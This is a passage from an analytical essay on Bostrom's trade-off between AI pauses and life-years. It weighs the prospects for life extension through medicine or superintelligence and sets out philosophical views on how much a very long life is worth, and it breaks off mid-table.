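Alignment research and the ban prevent the same number of deaths, but the research saves about three times as many life-years. Someone who argues for a permanent ban can count everyone's ordinary years, which make up most of the 58 years, but not the years that only superintelligence would have provided.

The table covers only cases where the action prevents a catastrophe. A ban or a pause would also hold back the treatment in every case where AI would have gone well, which is a separate loss from delay.

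Real proposals don't always fit one row. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay. For people alive today, a delay of a century is almost the same as a permanent ban, because very few of them would live to see it end. The proposed ban also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. If this slowed ordinary medical research, death rates would fall more slowly than in a cohort table based on past trends.

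A pause can also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and, whenever the moment comes, decides to wait a little longer. It could happen even if nobody changed their mind. The people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, and so have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. If a ten-year pause had a 30% chance of becoming permanent, the expected years would fall from 171 to about 137:

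**(70% × 171) + (30% × 58) ≈ 137**

### Life extension without superintelligence

The value of a ban depends heavily on the assumption above that ordinary medicine has a 1% chance of controlling ageing. If that chance were 10%, the same as for superintelligence, and medicine could do it as quickly, a ban would save as many life-years as alignment research.

Bostrom considers whether death rates could fall before anyone launches superintelligence. The fall could come from weaker AI, from specialised uses of a powerful system that nobody has fully deployed, or from medical research done without AI. He doubts that it would come quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach enough people to affect death rates worldwide. If mortality changes sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he thinks it is more likely to rise. He finds a medical breakthrough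 more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

He accepts that a breakthrough would make a long wait much cheaper, even before anyone had received the treatment. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. As a rough check, five years at the present risk and 45 years at a tenth of it come to

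**5 + (45 × 10%) = 9.5 years' worth of today's risk**

Bostrom also runs his model with mortality falling, as soon as superintelligence is possible, to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The best pause is then longer, but not much longer unless people discount future years at a low rate. He gives no probability that mortality will fall.

The LessWrong commenter DaystarEld sees a glaring omission in Bostrom's paper, which models several rates of safety progress in detail but treats the main alternative way of saving people's lives as a sensitivity check. DaystarEld asks how likely biotechnology is to bring radical life extension within 20, 30 or 40 years, and argues that Bostrom implicitly puts the chance near zero in his main results. Without those probabilities, DaystarEld thinks, the paper represents the perspective of someone over 60 who has cancer and no family more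 than that of everyone alive today.

Other commenters on Bostrom's paper suggest ways of living longer without superintelligence. One proposes improving human intelligence, so that exceptionally able researchers could extend lives by centuries. Several mention cryonics. Bostrom replies that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that cryonic preservation has been good enough for decades, but hardly anyone signs up for it. Longevity medicine would attract more people, but technical progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up this progress. He also warns that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first.

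These are reasons to think the probability is low, but they don't supply the number DaystarEld asked for. We can at least see how much it matters. In Bostrom's simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years. If they would otherwise have 40 years, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%. Adding a chance that medicine provides the same 1,400 years without superintelligence lowers that limit:

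| Chance of 1,400 years without superintelligence | Expected years without a launch | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 97% |
| 10% | 176 | 87% |
| 25% | 380 | 73% |
| 50% | 720 | 49% |

DaystarEld is right that the missing probability affects the answer, but it would have to be high to reverse Bostrom's result at moderate levels of risk. It has a larger effect on the value of using a permanent ban to prevent a catastrophe. That value triples if the probability rises from 1% to 10%.

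How much a person gains from a breakthrough depends on its probability, its date and the person's age. Suppose ordinary medicine has a 10% chance of controlling ageing 30 years from now. On GeoRank's world table, a 30-year-old has about 48 ordinary years left and at least an 83% chance of reaching 60. The possible treatment adds at least 114 years to her expected years left. A 70-year-old would have to reach 100 to benefit, and very few do. Under a permanent ban, almost all the extended years would therefore go to people who are young today, whereas aligned superintelligence that arrived soon might also save many of the old.

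## How likely a large extension is, how long, and for whom

The examples above used illustrative chances of a 1,400-year life, 10% with aligned superintelligence and 1% without it. Anyone who counts extended years has to replace these figures with judgements about whether a treatment would arrive, how much life it would add, and how many people alive today would receive it.

### Amodei's argument for a doubled lifespan

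Dario Amodei, who worked as a biologist before running the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known hopeful case in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, which can design experiments and direct laboratory work. His argument runs as follows:

1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
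2. More talent would bring such discoveries sooner. The same few researchers often make several of them, and biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time. This could speed them up at least tenfold and fit 50–100 years of progress into 5–10.
4. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. Another century's worth of progress might double it again, to 150.
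5. People who live that long may still be alive when better treatments arrive, and so might be able to live as long as they want. Longevity researchers call this "escape velocity".

Amodei's claims about speed are easier to defend than his jump to a lifespan of 150. He allows for experiments that can't be sped up, and he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. But the 20th century's gains in life expectancy came largely from preventing early deaths, mostly in childhood. Saving a two-year-old from an infection can add 70 years to her life without slowing her ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference and trusts the long-run trend anyway, because smooth trends often combine very different kinds of progress. He also mentions drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples show that lifespans can vary,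 but not how hard it would be to lengthen ours.

Amodei gives no probability for any of this, and he says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible. At Davos in January 2025, he repeated his claim that human lifespans could double, calling a doubling "not at all crazy" and saying it might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

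Longevity researchers have disagreed for decades about how much medicine could lengthen human life. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) criticised leading biologists, including David Sinclair, for saying it could do so by only about 30%. De Grey thought that modest successes would lead to much larger ones. A 30% gain would add roughly 24 years to an 80-year life, close to the 20 years in Bostrom's modest case.

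### The slowdown in life expectancy

The main sceptical evidence comes from "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", published in *Nature Aging* in 2024 by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues. They analysed changes in death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, published by Olshansky's university, UIC, gives the average gain in the longest-lived populations as six and a half years. That is about 0.22 years per calendar year, and the pace has been slowing.

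The title is easy to misread. As *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* explains, Olshansky and his colleagues use "radical life extension" for a rise of about 0.3 years per calendar year, or three years a decade. This is far less than medical control of ageing. They also found that:

- On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now in these populations can expect to reach 100. The highest figures, in Hong Kong, are 12.8% and 4.4%.
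- Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut in death rates from all causes. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would require 9.5%.
- A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

A person who survives one disease of old age soon faces several others. If the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, then halving it at every age adds only about seven years, because the risk doubles again in that time. Curing diseases one at a time therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), the biologist William Mair points out that average life expectancy rose over the period while maximum lifespan did not change.

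Few critics dispute the data. The biologist Steven Austad called the paper a compelling account of the recent past. De Grey accepted its evidence but objected that it gave no basis for calling breakthroughs against ageing implausible in its title. Olshansky and his colleagues write that the limits they describe "are not brick walls", and Olshansky wants more investment in the biology of ageing.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a study from January 2026, also finds that gains are slowing, though parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland are still advancing. It gives a historical reason for caution about limits. In the 1960s many people thought death rates had little further to fall, and then better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought large improvements.

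The trend is good evidence about what present methods can achieve, including when AI applies them faster. If AI cured cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, as Amodei hopes, life expectancy might approach 110 on Olshansky's figures, still 40 years short of a doubling. Any larger gain would have to come from slowing ageing itself, and we can't tell from past death rates whether AI could do that, because nobody in the data received such a treatment. The study therefore supports a low probability of a large extension from ordinary medicine on its present course, but it has much less bearing on the probability of one from superintelligence.

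### How far ageing would have to slow

A rough model shows how much more a 1,400-year life demands than a 150-year one. On GeoRank's world table, a 30-year-old has about 48 years left. We can give her a starting risk of death that produces this figure when the risk rises by 10% with each year of age, then reduce the yearly rise:

| Yearly rise in her risk of death | Average years left at 30 |
|---|---|
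| 10%, roughly as now | 48 |
| 5% | about 80 |
| 3% | about 117 |
| 1% | about 250 |

Halving the yearly rise in her risk of death adds 32 years to her life. For her to live to almost 150, the rise has to fall by more than two-thirds. Even a 1% rise leaves her with about 250 years, so an average near Bostrom's 1,400 requires medicine to stop ageing almost completely. A weaker treatment could still lead to a very long life if better ones kept arriving in time, but that would take a long run of successes.

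Forecasts of maximum lifespan are much lower. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, estimates that without any change to ageing, the limit is about 120–130 years for an individual and probably close to 100 for a population's average. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, cites an estimate that even in ideal conditions the body would lose the ability to sustain itself between the ages of 120 and 150.

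In 2000 Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both agree that this would take a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad is still optimistic, while Olshansky is more sceptical. Even if Austad wins, one person's survival to 150 would be weak evidence of how long everyone else will live, just as Calment's survival to 122 is weak evidence of how long her neighbours lived.

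### Results in animals and in people

The largest effects so far are in animals. According to the 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Cellular reprogramming, which uses a few genes to return adult cells to an earlier state, has also extended the remaining lives of aged animals.

Full reprogramming turns an adult cell into something like a stem cell, which would be disastrous in a working organ. Partial reprogramming aims to restore a cell's youthful features without erasing its specialised role. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, describes a 2020 experiment in which Sinclair's laboratory and its collaborators activated three reprogramming genes in mice. The treatment regenerated damaged optic nerves and reversed vision loss in old mice and mice with glaucoma. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, has since tried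 the approach in rodents and monkeys and reports no serious adverse effects.

In June 2026, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had treated the first person with ER-100, its version of the therapy. A virus carries the three genes into cells of the optic nerve, and an antibiotic switches them on. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with another condition that damages the nerve. The trial mainly tests safety but also measures vision.

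Even a complete success would leave most of the question open. Researchers worry that reprogramming could make some cells cancerous, and Kaeberlein told Ledford that the eye is a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to threaten a patient's life. The company's chief scientific officer said it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation at this point. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, doubts that any current proposal, including reprogramming, would let people live as long as they like. It predicts that attempts to stop ageing throughout the body would have serious side effects.

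AI has already contributed to a drug in late-stage trials. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that AI identified the protein the drug acts on and that generative AI designed the molecule. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The larger trial, with 320 patients, tests whether the drug slows the loss of lung function, not whether it slows ageing.

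The evidence that rentosertib affects ageing comes from a separate analysis of blood from 42 patients in the earlier trial. The researchers estimated the patients' biological age from proteins in the blood, using six computer models called "ageing clocks". Qazinform's *AI-designed drug may slow signs of human aging* reports that among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day, four of the clocks showed reductions of 2.71 to 3.46 years after four weeks.

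Those four clocks estimate a person's age. The other two estimate the risk of illness and early death, and Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* reports that they showed no real change. A patient's blood can therefore look younger even if she is no less likely to die. The drug may also have changed the blood by treating the lungs, though the dose that helped the lungs most was not the one with the strongest effect on the clocks. With 42 patients, all of whom had the disease, the researchers could not tell whether the drug changed the blood directly or by treating the lungs.

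A Yale review published in August 2026 covered 51 human trials that used clocks estimating biological age from chemical marks on DNA. According to UA.News' *Yale scientists identify approaches linked to lower biological age*, metformin, semaglutide, some anti-inflammatory drugs, and exercise combined with a healthy diet lowered biological age on these clocks. The reviewers stressed that such changes don't prove that anyone will live longer. In healthy older adults, the best-supported measures, such as exercise and a shingles vaccination, changed the clock readings by only a few months over two to three years.

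No drug has yet slowed ageing in a large human trial, and the goals of companies working on ageing fall far short of a 1,400-year life. International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* reports that OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences used an AI model to redesign the proteins that reprogram cells. In the laboratory, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. Retro's stated goal is to add ten healthy years to human life. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, talks about the economic value of adding three.

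The science of 2026 therefore gives some support to a gain of several years, but almost none to a gain of centuries. Anyone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of stopping ageing has to rely mainly on an argument like Amodei's, that far more capable researchers would succeed where people have so far failed.

### From discovery to use

A treatment for ageing would be hard to test because ageing takes decades, but its effect on deaths could show up sooner in older people. If a treatment cut the annual risk of death for people in their seventies from 2% to 1%, then in a five-year trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated people, there would be about 49 deaths among the treated and 96 among the untreated. This would be strong evidence that the treatment worked, but it couldn't show that the effect would last for a century.

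The rentosertib results show why researchers can't yet rely on existing ageing clocks. A reliable one would shorten the wait, and Amodei guesses that it may be the most important missing tool. He also notes that we might double the human lifespan within 5–10 years and not know it. An estimate would still count those years, since people would gain them even if nobody had proved it, but without proof regulators would be slow to approve a treatment for healthy people.

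Amodei thinks trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he expects other highly effective treatments to take about a year. But rentosertib's lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that its approval would take three to four years from the start of the late-stage trial "under favorable conditions", although each patient takes the drug for only 52 weeks.

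Manufacturing would add to the delay. If factories could supply 500 million new patients a year, treating everyone now alive would take over 16 years. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so many people would die while waiting.

Access in poor countries is harder to predict. Amodei guesses that maybe half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years of powerful AI. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, so most Africans could not pay American prices. Access also depends on the form of the treatment, because a health service can deliver a single injection much more easily than a monthly therapy for life. Within rich countries, Amodei expects prices to fall as they did for mobile phones, and voters to demand access. Some people in every country would refuse the treatment.

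Late access to a treatment would cause a much smaller loss than permanent exclusion. At today's death rates, about 92% of people now alive will be alive in ten years and roughly 70% in 30 years. If a treatment reached rich countries after ten years and poor countries 20 years later, about three-quarters of the people alive when it first appeared would live through the extra wait. The share would probably be higher in Africa, where people are younger.

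### Multiplying the factors

With these delays included, the calculation for an average person alive today is

**expected extended years = chance the treatment is found × share of people still alive × share of those who get it × years it adds**

In the cautious case below, a treatment that adds 20 years of life becomes available 30 years from now, and two in five survivors get it. In the hopeful case, AI brings ageing under control within ten years, and four in five survivors get the treatment. The chances of discovery and the shares with access are illustrative judgements.

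| Factor | Cautious | Hopeful | Hopeful ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the treatment is found | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of people still alive | 70% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Share of those who get it | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Years it adds | 20 | 1,360 | 68 |
| **Expected extended years** | **1.1** | **about 500** | **about 450** |

The cautious result adds 1.1 years to the 44.8 ordinary years, or about 2.5%, so an analyst could leave it out without much harm. The hopeful result is 11 times the ordinary figure. Most of the difference comes from how many years the treatment adds. Changing only that factor in the cautious case raises the result to 76 years, while changing any other single factor raises it to at most 2.8 years.

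If the treatment adds 75 years, as in Amodei's doubled lifespan, and the other hopeful assumptions stay the same, the result drops from about 500 years to 28. Getting close to 500 would require escape velocity, the step in his argument he is least sure about.

A 10% chance that an average person gets a 1,400-year life already combines discovery, survival and access. It requires about a 14% chance that someone finds the treatment with the hopeful shares, or about 36% with the cautious shares. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of stopping ageing, but expects the treatment to come late and reach few people, should give the average person only about a 3% chance of such a life.

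Each length of life also needs its own probability, because a short extension is much more likely than a long one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a treatment that adds 20 years and a 1% chance of one that adds 1,360. With the hopeful shares for survival and access, the first contributes about 7 expected years and the second about 10. We could learn a good deal about the 50% from trials now under way, but much less about whether the 1% should be 0.1% or 5%, which would change the second treatment's contribution from about 1 expected year to about 50.

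## How much a person loses by missing a very long life

A person who misses 1,400 more years of life may not lose 35 times as much as one who misses 40, even though the time is 35 times as long. Most of the totals for extended years so far have added up the years, which assumes that the thousandth matters to someone today as much as the next one. Bostrom also assumes this in his simplest models but relaxes the assumption later. Whether it is right depends on why death is bad for the person who dies.

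### The good life that death takes away

Nagel's *Death* (1970) gave the best-known modern answer, the deprivation account. Being dead isn't unpleasant for the dead person, so if death is bad for her, it must be because it deprives her of good things. Mere biological survival isn't one of these goods. Nagel thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma, then dying 20 years later without waking. But he holds that the goods of life multiply with time, so more is better than less.

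Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, because by then nobody is left to harm. If he was right, a painless AI catastrophe would not harm the people it killed, however long they would otherwise have lived. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, accepts that death isn't bad in itself but argues that it can be bad compared with the life the person would otherwise have had. He concludes that radical life extension is generally desirable for people whose lives are worth living. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, points out that Epicurus's reasoning oddly implies that continuing to live could be good for someone even though dying wouldn't be bad for her.

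The philosopher Ben Bradley defends a precise version of the deprivation account:

**harm of a death = value of the life she would otherwise have had − value of the life she actually had**

The years she has already lived appear in both terms and cancel out, leaving only the value of the future she missed. If every year is equally good, missing 1,400 years is 35 times as bad as missing 40. If years after superintelligence are twice as good as years now, as in one of Bostrom's cases, it is 70 times as bad. The deprivation account therefore gives no reason to lower the factor of 35 unless the later years are worse.

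Measuring a death's harm against what would otherwise have happened works poorly when the death has more than one sufficient cause, as McMahan notes. Suppose one AI system kills everyone on Monday and a second would have done so on Tuesday. A strict comparison implies that the first system took one day from each victim, which seems far too little.

### Missing something you had no reason to expect

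Nagel had a doubt about his own account. The poet Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and most people find only the first death tragic. Perhaps we object only to losses that not everyone suffers. Missing a thousand years may be no more a misfortune for a human than blindness is for a mole. Nagel thought we must set a limit on how remote a possibility can be if missing it is to count as a misfortune.

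The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) raises the question of why only some of the things we miss should trouble us. The philosopher Kai Draper answers that whether we should be troubled depends on what we could reasonably expect. A woman would be better off if a stranger left her a fortune, but she has no reason to be upset that none did. If extended years are like the fortune, a person who dies without them suffers no serious loss beyond her 40 ordinary years, and the factor drops from 35 to 1.

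Nagel's reply to his own doubt also works against this use of Draper's point. If everyone were certain to die after six months of agony, its inevitability wouldn't make the agony any less bad. He sees no reason why a loss should be different, and adds that if people normally lived for a thousand years, "death at 80 would be a tragedy."

Draper's point is more convincing about feelings than about value. If a fire destroys a winning lottery ticket before the owner has checked the numbers, she won't grieve, but she has still lost the prize, and someone who could have put the fire out had a reason to do so. A near-termist estimate is about reasons of that kind. It also already accounts for low expectations, since a 1% chance of a very long life adds only 1% of the extra years. Ignoring those years because nobody expected them would count their improbability twice.

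### Ties to a distant self

A person of 900 might remember nothing of her first century and share none of the aims she had then. In his later work, McMahan developed the time-relative interest account, which allows for such changes by multiplying each future benefit by the strength of the psychological ties between the person now and the person who will receive it. These ties include memories, beliefs, plans and traits of character. The account explains why many people think a 20-year-old loses more by dying than a newborn does, although the newborn misses more years, since a newborn has hardly any ties to the adult she would become.

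To see what this does to the factor of 35, suppose a person's ties to her future self weaken by a fixed percentage each year, as in Gustafsson and Kosonen's example of a simulation that forgets its past. With Bostrom's hazards of 1 in 40 for an ordinary life and 1 in 1,400 for a long one, the number of years, weighted by the strength of her ties, is

**1 ÷ (mortality hazard + yearly weakening of ties)**

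| Yearly weakening of ties | Ties left after 100 years | Weighted years, ordinary life | Weighted years, long life | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 38 | 583 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 33 | 175 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 37% | 29 | 93 | 3.3 |

Nobody has measured how fast these ties weaken. At a rate of 1% a year, a person would still have about two-thirds of her ties to her 30-year-old self at 70, which doesn't seem extreme. That rate is enough to remove nine-tenths of the factor. The calculation resembles pure time preference, but it gives later years less weight because the ties are weaker. A treatment that preserved people's memories and characters would therefore restore the value of those years, however far off they were.

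The philosopher David Lewis drew a more drastic conclusion from the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. Lewis imagined that Methuselah's memories and character faded until, in old age, he had nothing left from his youth. For simplicity, we can suppose that direct connections of memory and character last 137 years, a figure Lewis chose arbitrarily, and then stop. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), Lewis held that a body that outlives these connections comes to embody a different person.

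On this view, someone alive today can lose at most the next 137 years. With a hazard of 1 in 1,400, she could expect to live about 130 of them:

**1,400 × (1 − e^(−137/1,400)) ≈ 130**

The factor is then about 3.3. A near-termist estimate would also have to leave out the remaining years because they would belong to people who don't yet exist, which is why it leaves out the unborn.

According to the same abstract, the standard psychological theory of identity holds that a future person can be you without any direct connection to you, as long as an overlapping chain of connections links you. A woman of 900 may remember being 850, and at 850 she remembered being 800, and so on back to the present. If the chain is all that matters, the factor stays at 35.

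Big Questions Online defends caring about one's distant self by comparing the Methuselah case with ordinary life. People's values change as they age, sometimes through sudden religious or political conversions, yet nobody would conclude that a person has no reason to care what happens to her after her conversion. This is a good argument against a sharp cut-off. It is weaker against McMahan's account, because a convert usually still remembers her childhood and loves the same people, so most of her psychological ties survive. The gradual version seems more plausible than either extreme, but the factor it gives depends on a rate that we can only guess.

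### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought anyone would face the same problem. If a person's character stays the same, they eventually run out of experiences that could mean anything to them. If it changes enough to keep them interested, it is unclear why the later life should appeal to them now. He still regarded an early death as a misfortune.

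Williams's argument concerns an endless life, but boredom could also set in early enough to matter in much shorter lives, averaging 1,400 years. Suppose the treatment works and life stays good for 300 years, after which more years are worth nothing to the person. They can then expect about 270 good years, which lowers the factor from 35 to about 7. If boredom comes after 1,000 years, they can expect about 715 good years, and the factor is 18. Even on a fairly pessimistic reading of Williams, then, most of what a person could lose is the extra years.

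The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that longer lives would add little happiness and weaken love, ambition and the urge to make art. Mosakas finds these objections generally unpersuasive. Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, argues against life extension on other grounds, but he is "pretty sure" he could stay interested for at least a couple of millennia.

Another reply to Williams is that forgetting makes boredom less likely. Someone who last read a favourite novel 200 years ago could enjoy it almost as if it were new. But forgetting also weakens the ties that McMahan's account relies on, so the more a person forgets, the less reason she may have now to care about being alive at 900.

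### Whether later years are worth less

Even without boredom, extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. In Bostrom's example, most people would value a ten-year extension more if they otherwise had 30 years than if they had 1,390. He also imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining life and tails kills you at once. Few people would accept it, even with an added $10,000. One explanation, suggested by Gregory Lewis, is that people do the things they value most first and then move on to less valuable ones.

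Bostrom models this with a standard formula in which the value of *x* years rises in proportion to *x* to the power of 1 − γ. The curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra years lose value. At zero, every year is worth the same. Health economists' estimates of how people value length of life imply a curvature of about 0.15 to 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26 as his middle case. Applied directly to 1,400 and 40 years, that gives

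**(1,400 ÷ 40)^(1 − 0.26) = 35^0.74 ≈ 14**

| Curvature | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times |
| 0.15 | about 21 times |
| 0.26 | about 14 times |
| 0.35 | about 10 times |

For someone with a 10% chance of the longer life, a curvature of 0.26 makes her expected loss about 2.3 times the ordinary loss, compared with 4.4 times when all years count equally.

The figure of 14 is only a rough guide. Bostrom applies the curvature to quality-adjusted years that he has already discounted for time, not to raw years. The estimates also come from studies of ordinary lifespans, so using them for 1,400 years goes far beyond the evidence.

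We can test the formula by checking whether people would accept the gambles it predicts they would. For the coin flip, a person with a curvature of 0.26 would want at least a 60% chance of heads, which seems reasonable. But she would also give up a guaranteed 40 years for a 7.2% chance of 1,400 years, with immediate death otherwise. Most people would probably refuse, which would mean that extra years lose value faster than the formula implies.

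Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, in which the value of a life approaches a ceiling as it gets longer. Applying this formula to raw years, with his setting for it, lowers the factor to about 7, and even an infinite life would be worth barely more. He treats the exponential formula as a check on his results because the first formula usually fits the data better.

It also matters where we start counting. The figure of 14 compares future years only. Suppose instead that the curve applies to a whole life, and take a 35-year-old who would die either at 75 or at 1,435. Her first 35 years have already used up the steepest part of the curve, which makes her 40 ordinary years less valuable as well. The factor rises to about 19:

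**(1,435^0.74 − 35^0.74) ÷ (75^0.74 − 35^0.74) ≈ 19**

An estimate that applies these adjustments and the one for weakening ties in full could count the same reluctance twice. People may turn down gambles on very long lives partly because they feel little connection with who they would be in 500 years.

### The "full cup" view

Bostrom describes, but rejects, a stronger version of the idea that later years matter less. On this "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little because a life can hold only so much. A person of 34 then loses about 36 valuable years in a catastrophe, whether or not medicine could have controlled ageing. The factor of 35 therefore falls almost to 1. It stays slightly higher because some people would ordinarily die before 70, and controlling ageing would let most of them reach that age.

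He distinguishes the full cup view from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan because they would otherwise miss their fair share. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer too, but the full cup limit would stay at about 70 because it depends on how much value a person can get from living.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it now. Many people over 70 face several illnesses at once, along with pain, loneliness and the loss of their independence. Extra years in that condition may understandably appeal to few of them, but that is no reason to think they would gain little from extra years with youthful health and their friends still alive.

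The view is also unattractive when applied to ordinary years, since it implies that an AI catastrophe would take almost nothing from the 340 million people aged 75 or over. Gregory Lewis wants to give priority to younger people, but he too rejects a sudden drop at 70. He thinks that if a fire trapped a 75-year-old and a 100-year-old who would live equally long if rescued, we would still prefer to save the 75-year-old. That judgement fits a gradual decline in the value of years better than a point after which more years add almost nothing.

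### What people want

In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked US adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments, 56% said they would not, and about two-thirds thought most other people would. Respondents' median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

If only the people who want a longer life lose anything by missing it, the average factor falls to about 14, which happens to match the result from Bostrom's curvature:

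**(38% × 35) + (62% × 1) ≈ 14**

This calculation is crude because Pew surveyed one country and asked about living to 120, far less than 1,400 years. A person who at 40 would be content to reach 90 may also want to live longer once they are 89.

Evidence from older people suggests that many of them would want to keep living. Bostrom cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The relatives and others who made decisions for them expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to trade time for health. These answers are good evidence against the full cup view, since the patients were well past 70 and often in poor health. But they don't show that anyone wants to live for centuries, because the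 question was about a single year.

*Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, a page on LessWrong, includes a reply to Bostrom's paper. The reply argues that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a 200-year or 1,000-year life. Its reasoning is that societies would give life extension some priority if most people wanted it, but they mostly see it as a neurotic wish of the super-rich. This raises the question of what happens to Bostrom's trade-off if significant life extension has basically no value. In a near-termist estimate, the factor would then be 1, leaving only ordinary years and any improvement in their quality.

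Low spending on ageing research is weak evidence that people place no value on longer lives. Many people may think the research is hopeless, and rich countries spend heavily on treating the diseases that kill older people. Bostrom cites Hall and Jones, who argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while extra years keep their value, so they spend a growing share of their income on health.

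If a person understands the offer of a long, healthy life and still wants to decline it, an estimate that counts 1,360 lost years for her is based on someone else's idea of what is good for her, although her own idea can also be wrong.

### Whether the years would do more good in new lives

Gregory Lewis argues that life extension is immoral because the universe can support only a limited amount of life, so one person's extra years leave fewer for others. If a treatment lets one woman live for 700 years instead of 70, she takes the place of nine people who could have lived for 70 years each, one after another.

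He combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The first 70 years of a new life then do more good than another 70 years for someone who has already lived a full life. Bostrom's curvature gives a similar result. With a curvature of 0.26, one 700-year life is worth about 5.5 times as much as one 70-year life, while ten separate 70-year lives are worth ten times as much as one.

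Lewis also imagines ten people who don't know which of the ten possible lives they will get. They can each live 70 years, or each take a one-in-ten chance of living 700 years and a nine-in-ten chance of never existing. He thinks they would choose the 70 years.

The same reasoning seems to favour a vast number of extremely short lives. Lewis replies that childhood is partly an investment in the greater goods of adulthood, so cutting lives very short would waste that investment. He guesses that the best lifespan may be only 50 to 60 years, less than most people live now.

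A person-affecting view rejects Lewis's argument because the nine people who would never be born lose nothing on this view, while the woman who misses the treatment loses 630 years. Lewis concedes that if we care only about people who already exist, life extension "seems a very good thing". His argument therefore doesn't change the factor of 35 for a near-termist estimate, apart from his separate point that later years are worth less. The argument is also about how to divide the years that humanity has, and an AI catastrophe would destroy both the long lives and the new ones.

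Lewis's main reply is that person-affecting views can rank outcomes in a circle. Take three possible worlds, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

| World | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Never exists |
| 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

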